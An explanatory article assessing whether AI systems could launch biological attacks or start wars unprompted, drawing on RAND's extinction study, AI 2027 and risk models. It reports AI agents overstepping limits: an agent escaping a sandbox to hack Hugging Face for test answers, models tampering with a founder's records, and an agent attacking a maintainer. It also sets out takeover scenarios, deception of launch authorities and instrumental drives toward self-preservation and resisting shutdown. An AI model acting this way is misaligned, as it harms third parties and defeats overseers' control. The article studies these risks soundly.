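# Could AI systems launch biological attacks or start wars on their own, and what would that require?

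## What it means for an AI system to decide on an attack

An AI-initiated attack is a biological attack or an act of war that an artificial intelligence (AI) system sets off, or plans and carries out, without a human directing it. People have long worried that machines could escape human control, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founding figures of computing, both wrote about it. The worry reached a much wider public in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic said openly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Engineered disease and nuclear war are among the means people mention most often.

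An AI system probably could not carry out a biological attack on its own at present, because it would need people or machines to do the laboratory work. Starting a war would require less of the system. The soldiers, missiles and chains of command already exist, so a lot depends on how much authority over them people give software and how far they trust its output. Governments have so far kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with humans, but they could change that. No AI system is known to have started either kind of attack unprompted.

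### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal using tools such as a browser, code or laboratory software. It breaks the goal into smaller jobs, does them, looks at the results and carries on, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question.

Definitions of an AI agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment supported by some 30 countries and international bodies, requires an agent to work with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of systems already in use, requires less independence. The system must do most of its work independently, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools, but it may still rely on its user for critical decisions.

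*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems' independence by what the system controls and what people control. At the lowest level, a model produces text that doesn't affect what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model picks which branch of the program to run, or which tool to call and with what inputs. A multi-step agent chooses which of its functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue, but people still determine what functions exist. At the highest level, the system is in control and writes and runs new code beyond any limits its developers set. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at this level, because the risk to people grows as they give up more control.

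By the summer of 2026, the best AI agents could complete some long tasks, at least on computers. Bengio and colleagues had found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their own progress, but their evidence stops before December 2025. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, July 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems, with its usual safeguards loosened. Over thousands of actions, the agent escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, September 2026) reports on a hacker group whose lead agent split each job into parts and assigned them to other agents. The group's agents found more than a dozen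 previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Both cases took place on computers, so they don't show what an agent can get done in a laboratory or on a battlefield.

### What "decide" means here

Here, "deciding" means selecting a course of action and pursuing it. A chess program decides on a move in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

Philosophers usually explain an action by the beliefs and desires of whoever performs it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. They doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, and prefer to speak of autonomy. Bengio and colleagues similarly define dangerous capabilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. This approach is enough for discussing attacks, because a missile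 launched by software does the same damage whether or not the software has mental states.

An attack doesn't require malice either, though people disagree about what to call such behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, headlines called the agent "rogue". Stokel-Walker reports that the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected, saying the agent had a task and found a way to cheat at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and noted that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The two descriptions are compatible, because the agent pursued a goal that people had given it by means that nobody had approved. Researchers call a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend *misalignment*, a term that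 covers mundane cases like this one.

An AI system could do something lethal without hating anyone or having the goal of killing people, because it could do so as a step towards another goal. A test of hacking skill, run with the safeguards turned down, is weak evidence about whether any system would go that far.

### Misuse, delegated decisions and unauthorised actions

Public debate often groups quite different events together. Lee's discussion of runaway agents covers chatbots that gave users instructions for biological weapons, criminals who hacked government databases, and drones that might one day choose whom to kill. It helps to sort such events by who made the decision.

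*Misuse* means that a person directs an AI system to help with an attack. For example, someone might ask a model to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with such research, which could also have served vaccine development, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). An engineer might also have a model write the software for a weapon, as developers in Russia did when they used Anthropic's model Claude to program a swarm of attack drones.

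In a *delegated decision*, people knowingly give an AI system the authority to choose or carry out a use of force. The usual military example is a drone that selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A more far-fetched biological example is a secret weapons programme whose leaders let an AI agent decide whether and when to release a pathogen.

An *unauthorised action* is a serious action by an AI system that nobody with authority over it requested or approved. For example, an agent doing routine research for a drug company might, without being asked, arrange work that leads to the release of a pathogen. An agent sorting sensor data for an army might issue an order to fire that no commander had authorised.

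An AI system decides on an attack only when people delegate the decision to it or when it acts without authorisation. Misuse is excluded because a human has already decided. Yet ABC News reports that many researchers worry much more about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries than about agents suddenly turning on humanity. Misuse is still indirectly relevant, since studies of how much AI helps human attackers also show what knowledge the systems contain.

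These categories are not perfectly distinct. Lee describes an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies by giving AI models tasks and leaving them to work out the steps in between. The attacker chose the aim but left most of the means to the software, which is still misuse. If the same person had told an agent to do as much harm as it could, in whatever way it judged best, the software would have chosen the target and weapon, and the case would be both misuse and a delegated decision. If a military defence system shoots down an airliner by mistake while acting within the authority people gave it, that is also a delegated decision, because its operators approved the arrangement even though they did not want the strike it produced.

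A government that deliberately lets software choose targets fits neither of the two usual categories well. Scribner reports that experts worry about two broad paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate malicious use from malfunctions, and count loss of control as a malfunction. Their closest category is what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control.

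In their analysis, active loss of control requires three conditions. A system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have put it in an environment that gives it the opportunity. They use the term for events much more severe than a single bad act, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. The Hugging Face agent took an unauthorised action, but people stayed in charge. The same conditions still apply to smaller events, and they help distinguish misuse, delegated decisions and unauthorised actions. In misuse, a human supplies the harmful intent. In a delegated decision, people deliberately supply the opportunity by granting permissions and connecting the system to something critical. In an unauthorised action, the harmful propensity has to come from the system itself, and the system needs access that nobody meant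 to be used in that way.

The remedies differ along the same lines. Anthropic banned the drone developers' accounts, but a ban does not stop an agent that acts without direction from a malicious customer. Law and military policy set the limits on delegated decisions. Developers have to rely on containment and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions, and OpenAI says it now evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone.

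### From a failed attempt to extinction

People who argue about whether AI could "kill us all" often have different events in mind. Scribner notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The range of possible outcomes is wider still, and they would require very different things.

| Outcome | What has to happen |
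|---|---|
| Failed attempt | A system pursues the aim and gets stuck, or someone stops it |
| Local biological attack | A harmful organism or toxin reaches people in one place; it need not spread any further |
| Pandemic | A disease passes from person to person faster than health authorities can contain it |
| Border clash | One armed unit fires, on a machine's order or on its mistaken warning |
| Nuclear war | Those with launch authority use it, or software has gained that authority |
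| Human extinction | Nobody survives anywhere, including in remote places and among people who isolate themselves |

These cases can't be ranked on a single scale. Causing a border clash requires no knowledge of biology, and a system that could do it might be useless at everything else. A failed attempt may harm nobody and still be very informative, because it would show that an AI system can adopt such an aim.

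The best-known study in this area covered only the bottom row. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could succeed in causing extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and they counted only the complete disappearance of the human species.

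They concluded that an AI system probably could not cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if it controlled all of the more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. They were less confident about disease and called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

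The study's findings about extinction give no reassurance about smaller disasters. It would count a nuclear war that killed half the people on Earth as a failure to cause extinction, and Vermeer himself calls the nuclear scenario cataclysmic. Some of the obstacles disappear when the outcome is smaller. The team thought an AI system would need four things, including the ability to carry on without humans once society had collapsed, but a system that set off a pandemic or a regional war would not need that ability. Smaller incidents are also poor evidence about larger risks. A drone that kills the wrong people provides evidence about drones and the rules for using them, but almost none about pandemics.

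### Why biology and war differ

To carry out a biological attack, somebody has to make or obtain the organism and bring it to its victims. An AI agent cannot do this physical work itself, so it would have to get people to do it, knowingly or not, or operate through laboratory machines. Lee cites a 2025 RAND report that says turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon still takes specialised expertise and the ability to translate instructions into laboratory work, and concludes that chatbots cannot autonomously create a biological weapon. That is hard to dispute for chatbots, which only produce text, but less settled for agents that can write to people and run software. Still, ABC News reports that in a biological catastrophe outlined by RAND's researchers, humans oversaw the attack and carried it out.

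In war, people have done most of the physical work before an AI system becomes involved. The weapons are ready, crews have the job of acting on orders, and commanders must respond to warnings within a limited time. An AI system would need authority over a weapon, access to one, or influence over someone who has either, but it would not need to build anything.

The main barrier on this route is institutional. The RAND researchers judged in 2025 that AI could not at the time cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command and control them have strict safeguards. According to ABC News, they added that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access to it. The first would be a delegated decision and the second an unauthorised action. The barrier is lower and less uniform for conventional weapons. The United States and Britain require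 appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, but in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross were still calling on countries to start negotiating binding international rules, Lee reports.

A government could put software in charge of a weapon by changing a policy, perhaps within days in a crisis, using equipment it already owns. By contrast, the barrier posed by laboratory work weakens only as machines take over the work or as AI agents become better at getting people to do it.

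Biological attacks and wars also differ in what happens after the first step. Once a contagious disease is released, it spreads without further action from the AI system or consent from anyone. A war requires at least two sides and a long series of human decisions to continue it. A strike that no one ordered becomes a war only if the other side retaliates, and leaders who learn of the mistake in time can admit it and refrain from further strikes.

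## What analysts say an AI would need, and how likely they think it is

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the May 2025 study behind Vermeer's article in Scientific American, lists what an AI-initiated attack would require. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon assumed the AI system had every advantage, including a wish to kill everyone. The study is therefore useful for identifying what could stop a determined system, but not for judging how likely such a system is.

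### RAND's four requirements

The team examined three threats: nuclear war, engineered disease and malicious geoengineering (here, deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings at length.

The researchers considered whether an AI system could bring about the use of nuclear weapons by having a place in the nuclear decision chain, gaining unauthorised access to it, or deceiving the people who hold launch authority. They expected any unauthorised access to come through computer networks, at some future time when safeguards were weak. To deceive people, the system could send them messages that make an adversary look more threatening, or feed them false technical data. The researchers thought none of these routes could plausibly lead to extinction.

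In the disease scenario, an AI system would have to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it and release it. It would need human helpers or robots capable of general tasks to do the physical work. It would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, which Vermeer describes as the key limitation. The team couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

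Geoengineering was the only threat they thought could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but they found it unclear what AI would contribute. They also noted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

From the three scenarios, the team drew four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
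- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch missiles
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI system that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

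The first requirement is weaker for outcomes short of human extinction. A system that set off a pandemic could have a much narrower aim than killing everyone, and a war might not require the system to have any aim. For example, a war could start if a warning system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and the people on duty believed the alert.

For the same reason, RAND's conclusion that human extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it warrants caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe requires no hostility or explicit intention to harm, and adds organisational failure and competition between developers to the usual causes. That is almost the opposite of RAND's conclusion, but the paper covers a wider class of outcomes, including irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human control. It is much easier to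 believe that a badly run institution could start a war by accident than that anyone could hunt down the last survivors without intending to.

### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, responded a month later with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI system that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, so the Observatory thinks RAND greatly overestimated what an AI would need.

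The objection is a good one against a study that counted only extinction, because taking control requires less killing. But taking control also requires more ability to enforce demands. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could start governing it. An AI system that killed 0.01 percent of a population would still need some way to enforce its demands afterwards.

The Observatory also criticizes RAND for looking at only three methods. A system much smarter than RAND's analysts might find a fourth, and in the Observatory's view nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by trying to look inside its mind. (A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far outperforms even the most capable people at all kinds of mental work.) One reader commented under the post that even such a system would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have offered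 at least one concrete strategy. The disagreement is hard to settle because RAND's failure to find a workable path is weak evidence about a system that can out-think RAND, and nobody can check the claim that some path must exist.

The Observatory and RAND disagree less than they appear to about how an AI system would get physical work done. The Observatory says RAND thought widespread, generally capable robots would be necessary, when an AI system could hire or persuade people to help. But a RAND passage quoted by The Sociable lists human assistance as the alternative to robots. Robots become essential only later in the scenario, when the human helpers are dying too. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If so, an AI system could gain a physical presence through robots that people had already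 bought, without building any itself.

The Observatory praises RAND for concentrating on capabilities and leaving aims out. It reasons that once a system is capable enough to take control, the danger exists whether the harmful aim comes from misalignment or from a human. That is sensible for deciding whether to worry about AI in general, but it doesn't help establish whether an AI system would attack on its own, because that depends on the system's aims as much as its capabilities.

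### Two scenarios in which one system gets everything

Two well-known publications from 2025 each describe an AI system that meets all of RAND's requirements and kills nearly everyone. In both, the AI uses biological weapons, but in quite different ways.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story, set out by date, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. During 2027 its models overtake the human researchers. One of them, Agent-4, becomes misaligned because OpenBrain trained it to succeed at difficult tasks but could check its honesty in only a narrow range of cases. Staff find signs of the misalignment, but with a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

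In this scenario, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself rather than the company. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals, and it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. China's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries let their AIs run zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace that looks like a diplomatic triumph but is really a bargain between them. In mid-2030, the system that results from this bargain releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

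By the time the AI system in *AI 2027* launches a biological attack, it controls factories and armies, has persuaded almost everyone who could stop it, and has robots that can keep it running. Since 2027, it has also had an aim that its developers didn't intend. It uses the attack to remove people who have already lost control. *AI 2027* contains very little about whether an AI system could launch such an attack *before* it ran the world. Earlier in the story, there are fears that models will help terrorists design biological weapons, but that would be misuse, and no such attack takes place.

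Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors argue for some of these steps in detail. They published forecasts to support *AI 2027*, covering when AI will automate AI research and how quickly progress will then accelerate. They also give reference points for the growth of the robot economy. For example, a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and countries have converted factories very quickly in wartime. They say the plot would work even if the system were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything.

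They are more tentative about the AI's goals. They wrote a separate supplement on what goals AI systems might have, but they acknowledge that the literature has reached no consensus and say they chose one specific hypothesis to be concrete. They describe the biological attack in two sentences, without arguing that the weapons would work, that nobody would notice in time or that the drones would find any survivors.

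Events since publication are mostly relevant to the early steps. In August 2026 the team judged, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that reality was moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the story. The story's section on automating coding had held up well. The part about China had done worse, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a national priority. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI and do better as a result, unless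 someone deliberately slows progress.

Faster AI research makes the first step in the story, building a superintelligence, much more plausible than it looked in 2025. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* said in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build one. Faster research doesn't prove him wrong, but it makes his position harder to rely on. It provides no evidence about the last step, since an AI laboratory could automate the work of every programmer it employs without anyone learning whether an engineered epidemic would succeed.

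*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the same group's account of what it thinks should happen, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The group evidently doesn't think the catastrophe is inevitable, and believes it would also require governments to let the race continue.

The best-known challenge to the biological step came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he accepted the premise of very powerful technology but objected that only one side has it in the story. If defenders have comparable AI, he argued, then "bio doom is far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied, in the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that humanity never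 works out how to make loyal AI in this ending. That is a fair reply within the story, because the defenders' systems either share the attacker's distorted aims or take orders from it.

But this reply limits what the scenario shows. If the attack succeeds because the defence has already changed sides, the pathogen contributes little to that success, and the scenario is no evidence that an AI system could win with a pathogen while people still run the hospitals and health agencies. Buterin's objection is strongest in that case, where a system with rivals attacks early.

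The second publication is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both worked on AI risk for many years. They argue that today's training methods give an AI system aims that nobody chose. In their view, a sufficiently intelligent system would achieve most aims better without humans, who can interfere with its plans and use resources it wants. They conclude that a system far smarter than humanity would find a way to get rid of us.

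Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last step with a story. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the superintelligent AI in the story explores many ways to gain power and then releases an engineered disease, and humanity then has to turn to the AI for the cure. Disease is a means of gaining power in their book, whereas in *AI 2027* it comes after AI has taken power. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they don't predict this particular plot. They claim that the smartest entity around would have many options, including some that no human has imagined.

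So showing that the story is implausible doesn't refute the book, because a mistake in the virology would rule out only one option out of many. But the story can't support the book either. The book argues for its claim about aims and for the claim that intelligence brings power, and infers from these that some lethal method exists. The story assumes that intelligence can substitute for laboratories, time and cooperation, which is the point a skeptic would dispute.

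RAND and these authors disagree more about how the requirements are related than about what they are. Vermeer treats the four requirements as separate obstacles, while in both scenarios superintelligence alone removes all of them at about the same time. The probability depends heavily on which view is right.

### The arithmetic of several conditions

Suppose that an attack requires five things to be true, and that each has a 50 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the five are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all of them hold is

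0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is the sceptics' best quantitative argument, and it explains why a plan can be unlikely to succeed even though no single step looks hard. It is also easy to misuse, since anyone can split five steps into ten, give each of them 50 percent again and get 0.1 percent. The steps have to be real, and each needs the probability it would have *if the earlier steps had already succeeded*. A system that has persuaded a thousand people to work for it is probably more capable than average, so the estimated chance that it can also hide its tracks should be higher.

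Now suppose that the five conditions share a cause. There is a 10 percent chance that someone builds a very capable AI, and such a system would raise each condition to 90 percent. To keep each condition at 50 percent overall, it has to be about 46 percent in the other nine cases out of ten. The joint probability becomes

0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.46⁵ ≈ 0.059 + 0.018 ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percent.

The total probability has more than doubled, even though no single condition has become more likely. About three quarters of it comes from the one case in ten in which the very capable AI exists. People can therefore agree on how likely each condition is and still disagree widely about the total probability. Much of the argument between RAND and its critics is a disagreement of this kind.

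Repeated attempts raise the chance of success further. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 27 percent chance of at least one success. With 8 percent per attempt, the same calculation gives 55 percent, but that is too high if the attempts share a cause, because more attempts don't change whether the very capable AI exists. If it exists, ten attempts almost certainly produce a success. If it doesn't, they produce one about 18 percent of the time. The overall chance is then about 26 percent. A shared cause therefore makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduces how much repetition adds.

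A first attempt can also make a second more or less likely. People who catch an AI system halfway through an attack would presumably shut it down and look for others like it. But a system that fails unnoticed might learn from the failure.

Alternative routes raise the total chance of an attack much as repeated attempts do. Three independent routes at 3 percent each give about 9 percent. If all the routes depend on one condition, though, the total can't exceed the chance of that condition. For example, if there is a 2 percent chance that any AI system ever aims to attack, the chance of a deliberate attack is at most 2 percent, however many routes there are. This is why the evidence on aims, which comes next, matters so much for the biological scenarios. It matters less for war, because some routes to war run through a malfunction or a false alarm and don't require an AI system that aims to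 attack.

### A risk model for lone attackers

The most explicit published calculation concerns human attackers. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to estimate expected deaths from the results of AI capability tests. Companies test whether their models can help with biological tasks, but governments can't judge how worried to be from a test score alone.

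The model covers one narrow kind of misuse, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It leaves out attacks by states and weapons such as anthrax. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

1. how many people there are with a given level of training
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
3. what share would get past the police and other safeguards
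4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
6. how many people would die if it did

He does this separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He then repeats the calculation for a world in which AI systems have passed two thresholds. The first is that an extra 10 percent of the science graduates succeed in making a virus when they have AI, as measured by a randomised trial in which people with and without AI attempt the same work. The second is that an expert panel judges attack plans made with AI's help to be satisfactory.

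Passing both thresholds raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000. All these figures apply only if nobody introduces further safeguards.

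The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the estimated risk grows only sevenfold because of the fourth quantity, how often capable people try. Most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try than people with doctorates in the field, even though he doubles their rate of trying in the world with AI. The rates range from 0.01 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year. Nobody can observe such low rates directly, and the estimated risk is proportional to them.

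He estimated the quantities from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey. The results are very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 percent to 13 percent for the yearly chance of an epidemic once AI has passed the thresholds. The low end of that range is no higher than his central estimate for a world without AI.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, helped run a survey for the project. The reviewers' middle estimates were a little lower than Righetti's: an increase from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent a year, and from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000. It is somewhat reassuring that others reached similar estimates, but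 the reviewers were responding to his analysis and used his breakdown of the problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate calculations would be. Righetti points to an older dispute about nuclear terrorism, in which two analysts used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Forecasters have also misjudged this field before, when the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance surprised them.

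The 1.0 percent can't be treated as the chance that an AI system attacks on its own, because the first four quantities describe people. Analysts can count the world's biologists and use the small number of past terrorists to estimate how many would try. There is no comparable record for AI agents, since none is known to have tried. The second quantity measures what people can do in a laboratory with a chatbot's advice, but an agent has no hands to do the lab work. The third depends on how well the authorities catch human plotters. An agent might be easier to catch, because its developer can record everything it does, or harder, because investigators aren't used to looking for it.

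Only the last two quantities carry over to an AI-initiated epidemic, because a virus spreads the same way whoever released it. So the model provides some evidence about how bad such an epidemic might be, but almost none about how often to expect one.

### What people mean by their probability of doom

Newspapers usually report a different kind of figure, *p(doom)*, which is AI researchers' term for a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner collected several of these guesses in September 2026. AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 percent. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has estimated 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk around 20 percent. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, says that any number is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, known for his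 early work on neural networks, gave 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "just giving you their gut feeling".

Vermeer also writes in Scientific American that forecasts often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but his team doubted that such predictions help policymakers. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes and of experts' judgements about them, describes deep uncertainty and methodological challenges in the wider literature.

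| Source of the estimate | Event | Figure | Who decides on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% a year at baseline; 1.0% once AI passes both thresholds | A person |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% a year; 0.6% | A person |
| Forecasts that Vermeer mentions | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Often 0–10% | A person or an AI system |
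| Hinton | Doom, with no date given | 10–20% | A person or an AI system, if there is an attack at all |
| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome, with no date given | 10–25% | The same |
| Musk | Doom, with no date given | About 20% | The same |
| Yampolskiy | Doom, with no date given | 99.99% | The same |

The rows measure different outcomes, so converting them to the same units doesn't make them comparable. If Righetti's 1.0 percent a year stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be a little under 10 percent, close to the bottom of Hinton's range. In Righetti's central case, however, the epidemic kills 2.5 million people, about 0.03 percent of humanity, which would be a terrible disaster but not what anyone means by doom.

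A p(doom) estimate doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the risk of an AI-initiated attack. The risk of an attack could be higher than someone's p(doom), because most attacks wouldn't destroy civilisation. It could also be lower, because doom includes attacks that humans direct, and some people also count a gradual loss of control without any attack.

None of the figures in the table gives the chance that an AI system launches a biological attack or starts a war on its own. A forecaster estimating that chance would have to replace Righetti's estimate of how many people would try with an estimate of how often AI systems adopt such an aim, and base it on experiments on AI systems instead of the history of terrorism.

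## Whether an AI system would adopt such an aim

There are no past cases of an AI system adopting mass killing as an aim, so the evidence on whether one would is indirect. Some of it is theoretical and concerns what would be useful to a capable system, whatever its goal. Most of the rest comes from tests in which models could do something less serious, such as blackmail or sabotage, and sometimes did. When models did harm in those tests, it was nearly always to finish a task or protect something. The systems of 2026 are therefore unlikely to choose mass violence, though the chance is higher for a system whose task involves weapons.

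### Where a harmful aim could come from

A person can give an AI system a harmful aim. In April 2023 an anonymous user instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but got no further. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but models refuse less reliably when the harm is less obvious. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants to a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding it from his investors. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In one run GPT-5.5 disguised the payment in a spreadsheet, then refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest the board had approved it.

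Causing harm can also help an AI system achieve an assigned goal, even if whoever set the goal intended no harm. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the answers to a test. Lynch and colleagues mention a case from ordinary use in which an autonomous agent submitted code to a programming library and the volunteer who maintains it rejected the code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

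Training is another possible source. Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader gives high scores to work that only looks finished, training reinforces the behaviour that made it look finished. Over many tasks, the model might learn to pursue high scores in general, which nobody intended.

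Finally, a system might do harm because it has misread its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A military system could similarly mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

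### The argument from useful sub-goals

Some theorists expect AI systems to behave dangerously in pursuit of almost any goal, even a harmless one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing nearly any goal would have reason to protect itself, acquire resources and prevent people from changing the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers and can't prove any if it is switched off.

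Suppose a system can reach any of ten outcomes if it keeps running, but only one if somebody shuts it down. If its goal ranks the eleven outcomes at random, shutdown ranks first one time in eleven, so about 91 percent of possible goals favour staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many decision problems, most goals give a perfectly rational system a reason to keep its options open.

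One objection is that developers don't draw goals at random. They choose training data and reward behaviour they like, so counting possible goals is weak evidence of which goals their systems will have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that goals are random, and still found only some of the tendencies Bostrom expected. In his analysis, rational agents tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency for them to acquire resources or preserve themselves, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

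Another objection is that trained systems need not pursue goals so single-mindedly. A language model learns from human writing and then from examples of acceptable conduct, and it may end up with a loose collection of habits instead of one overriding goal. Such a system could finish a report and stop, with no tendency to resist being switched off. Turner himself has since argued that reward shapes how a system behaves without necessarily becoming its goal.

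The usual reply is that developers train agents to persist through obstacles because customers want this. An agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to act like one throughout a difficult task. The tests described below support this reply fairly well, at least for tasks that last hours or days.

A third objection applies specifically to violence, which is a poor way to achieve most goals. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a failed attack would probably end in shutdown. Suppose a system could achieve 90 percent of its goal by cooperating, all of it through a successful attack, and none of it if the attack failed. Attacking would be the better choice only if it had more than a 90 percent chance of success. If people were about to replace the system, and cooperating would achieve only 10 percent of its goal, the attack would need only a better than 10 percent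 chance. It would also have to be a better choice than every nonviolent option, such as persuading people to postpone the replacement.

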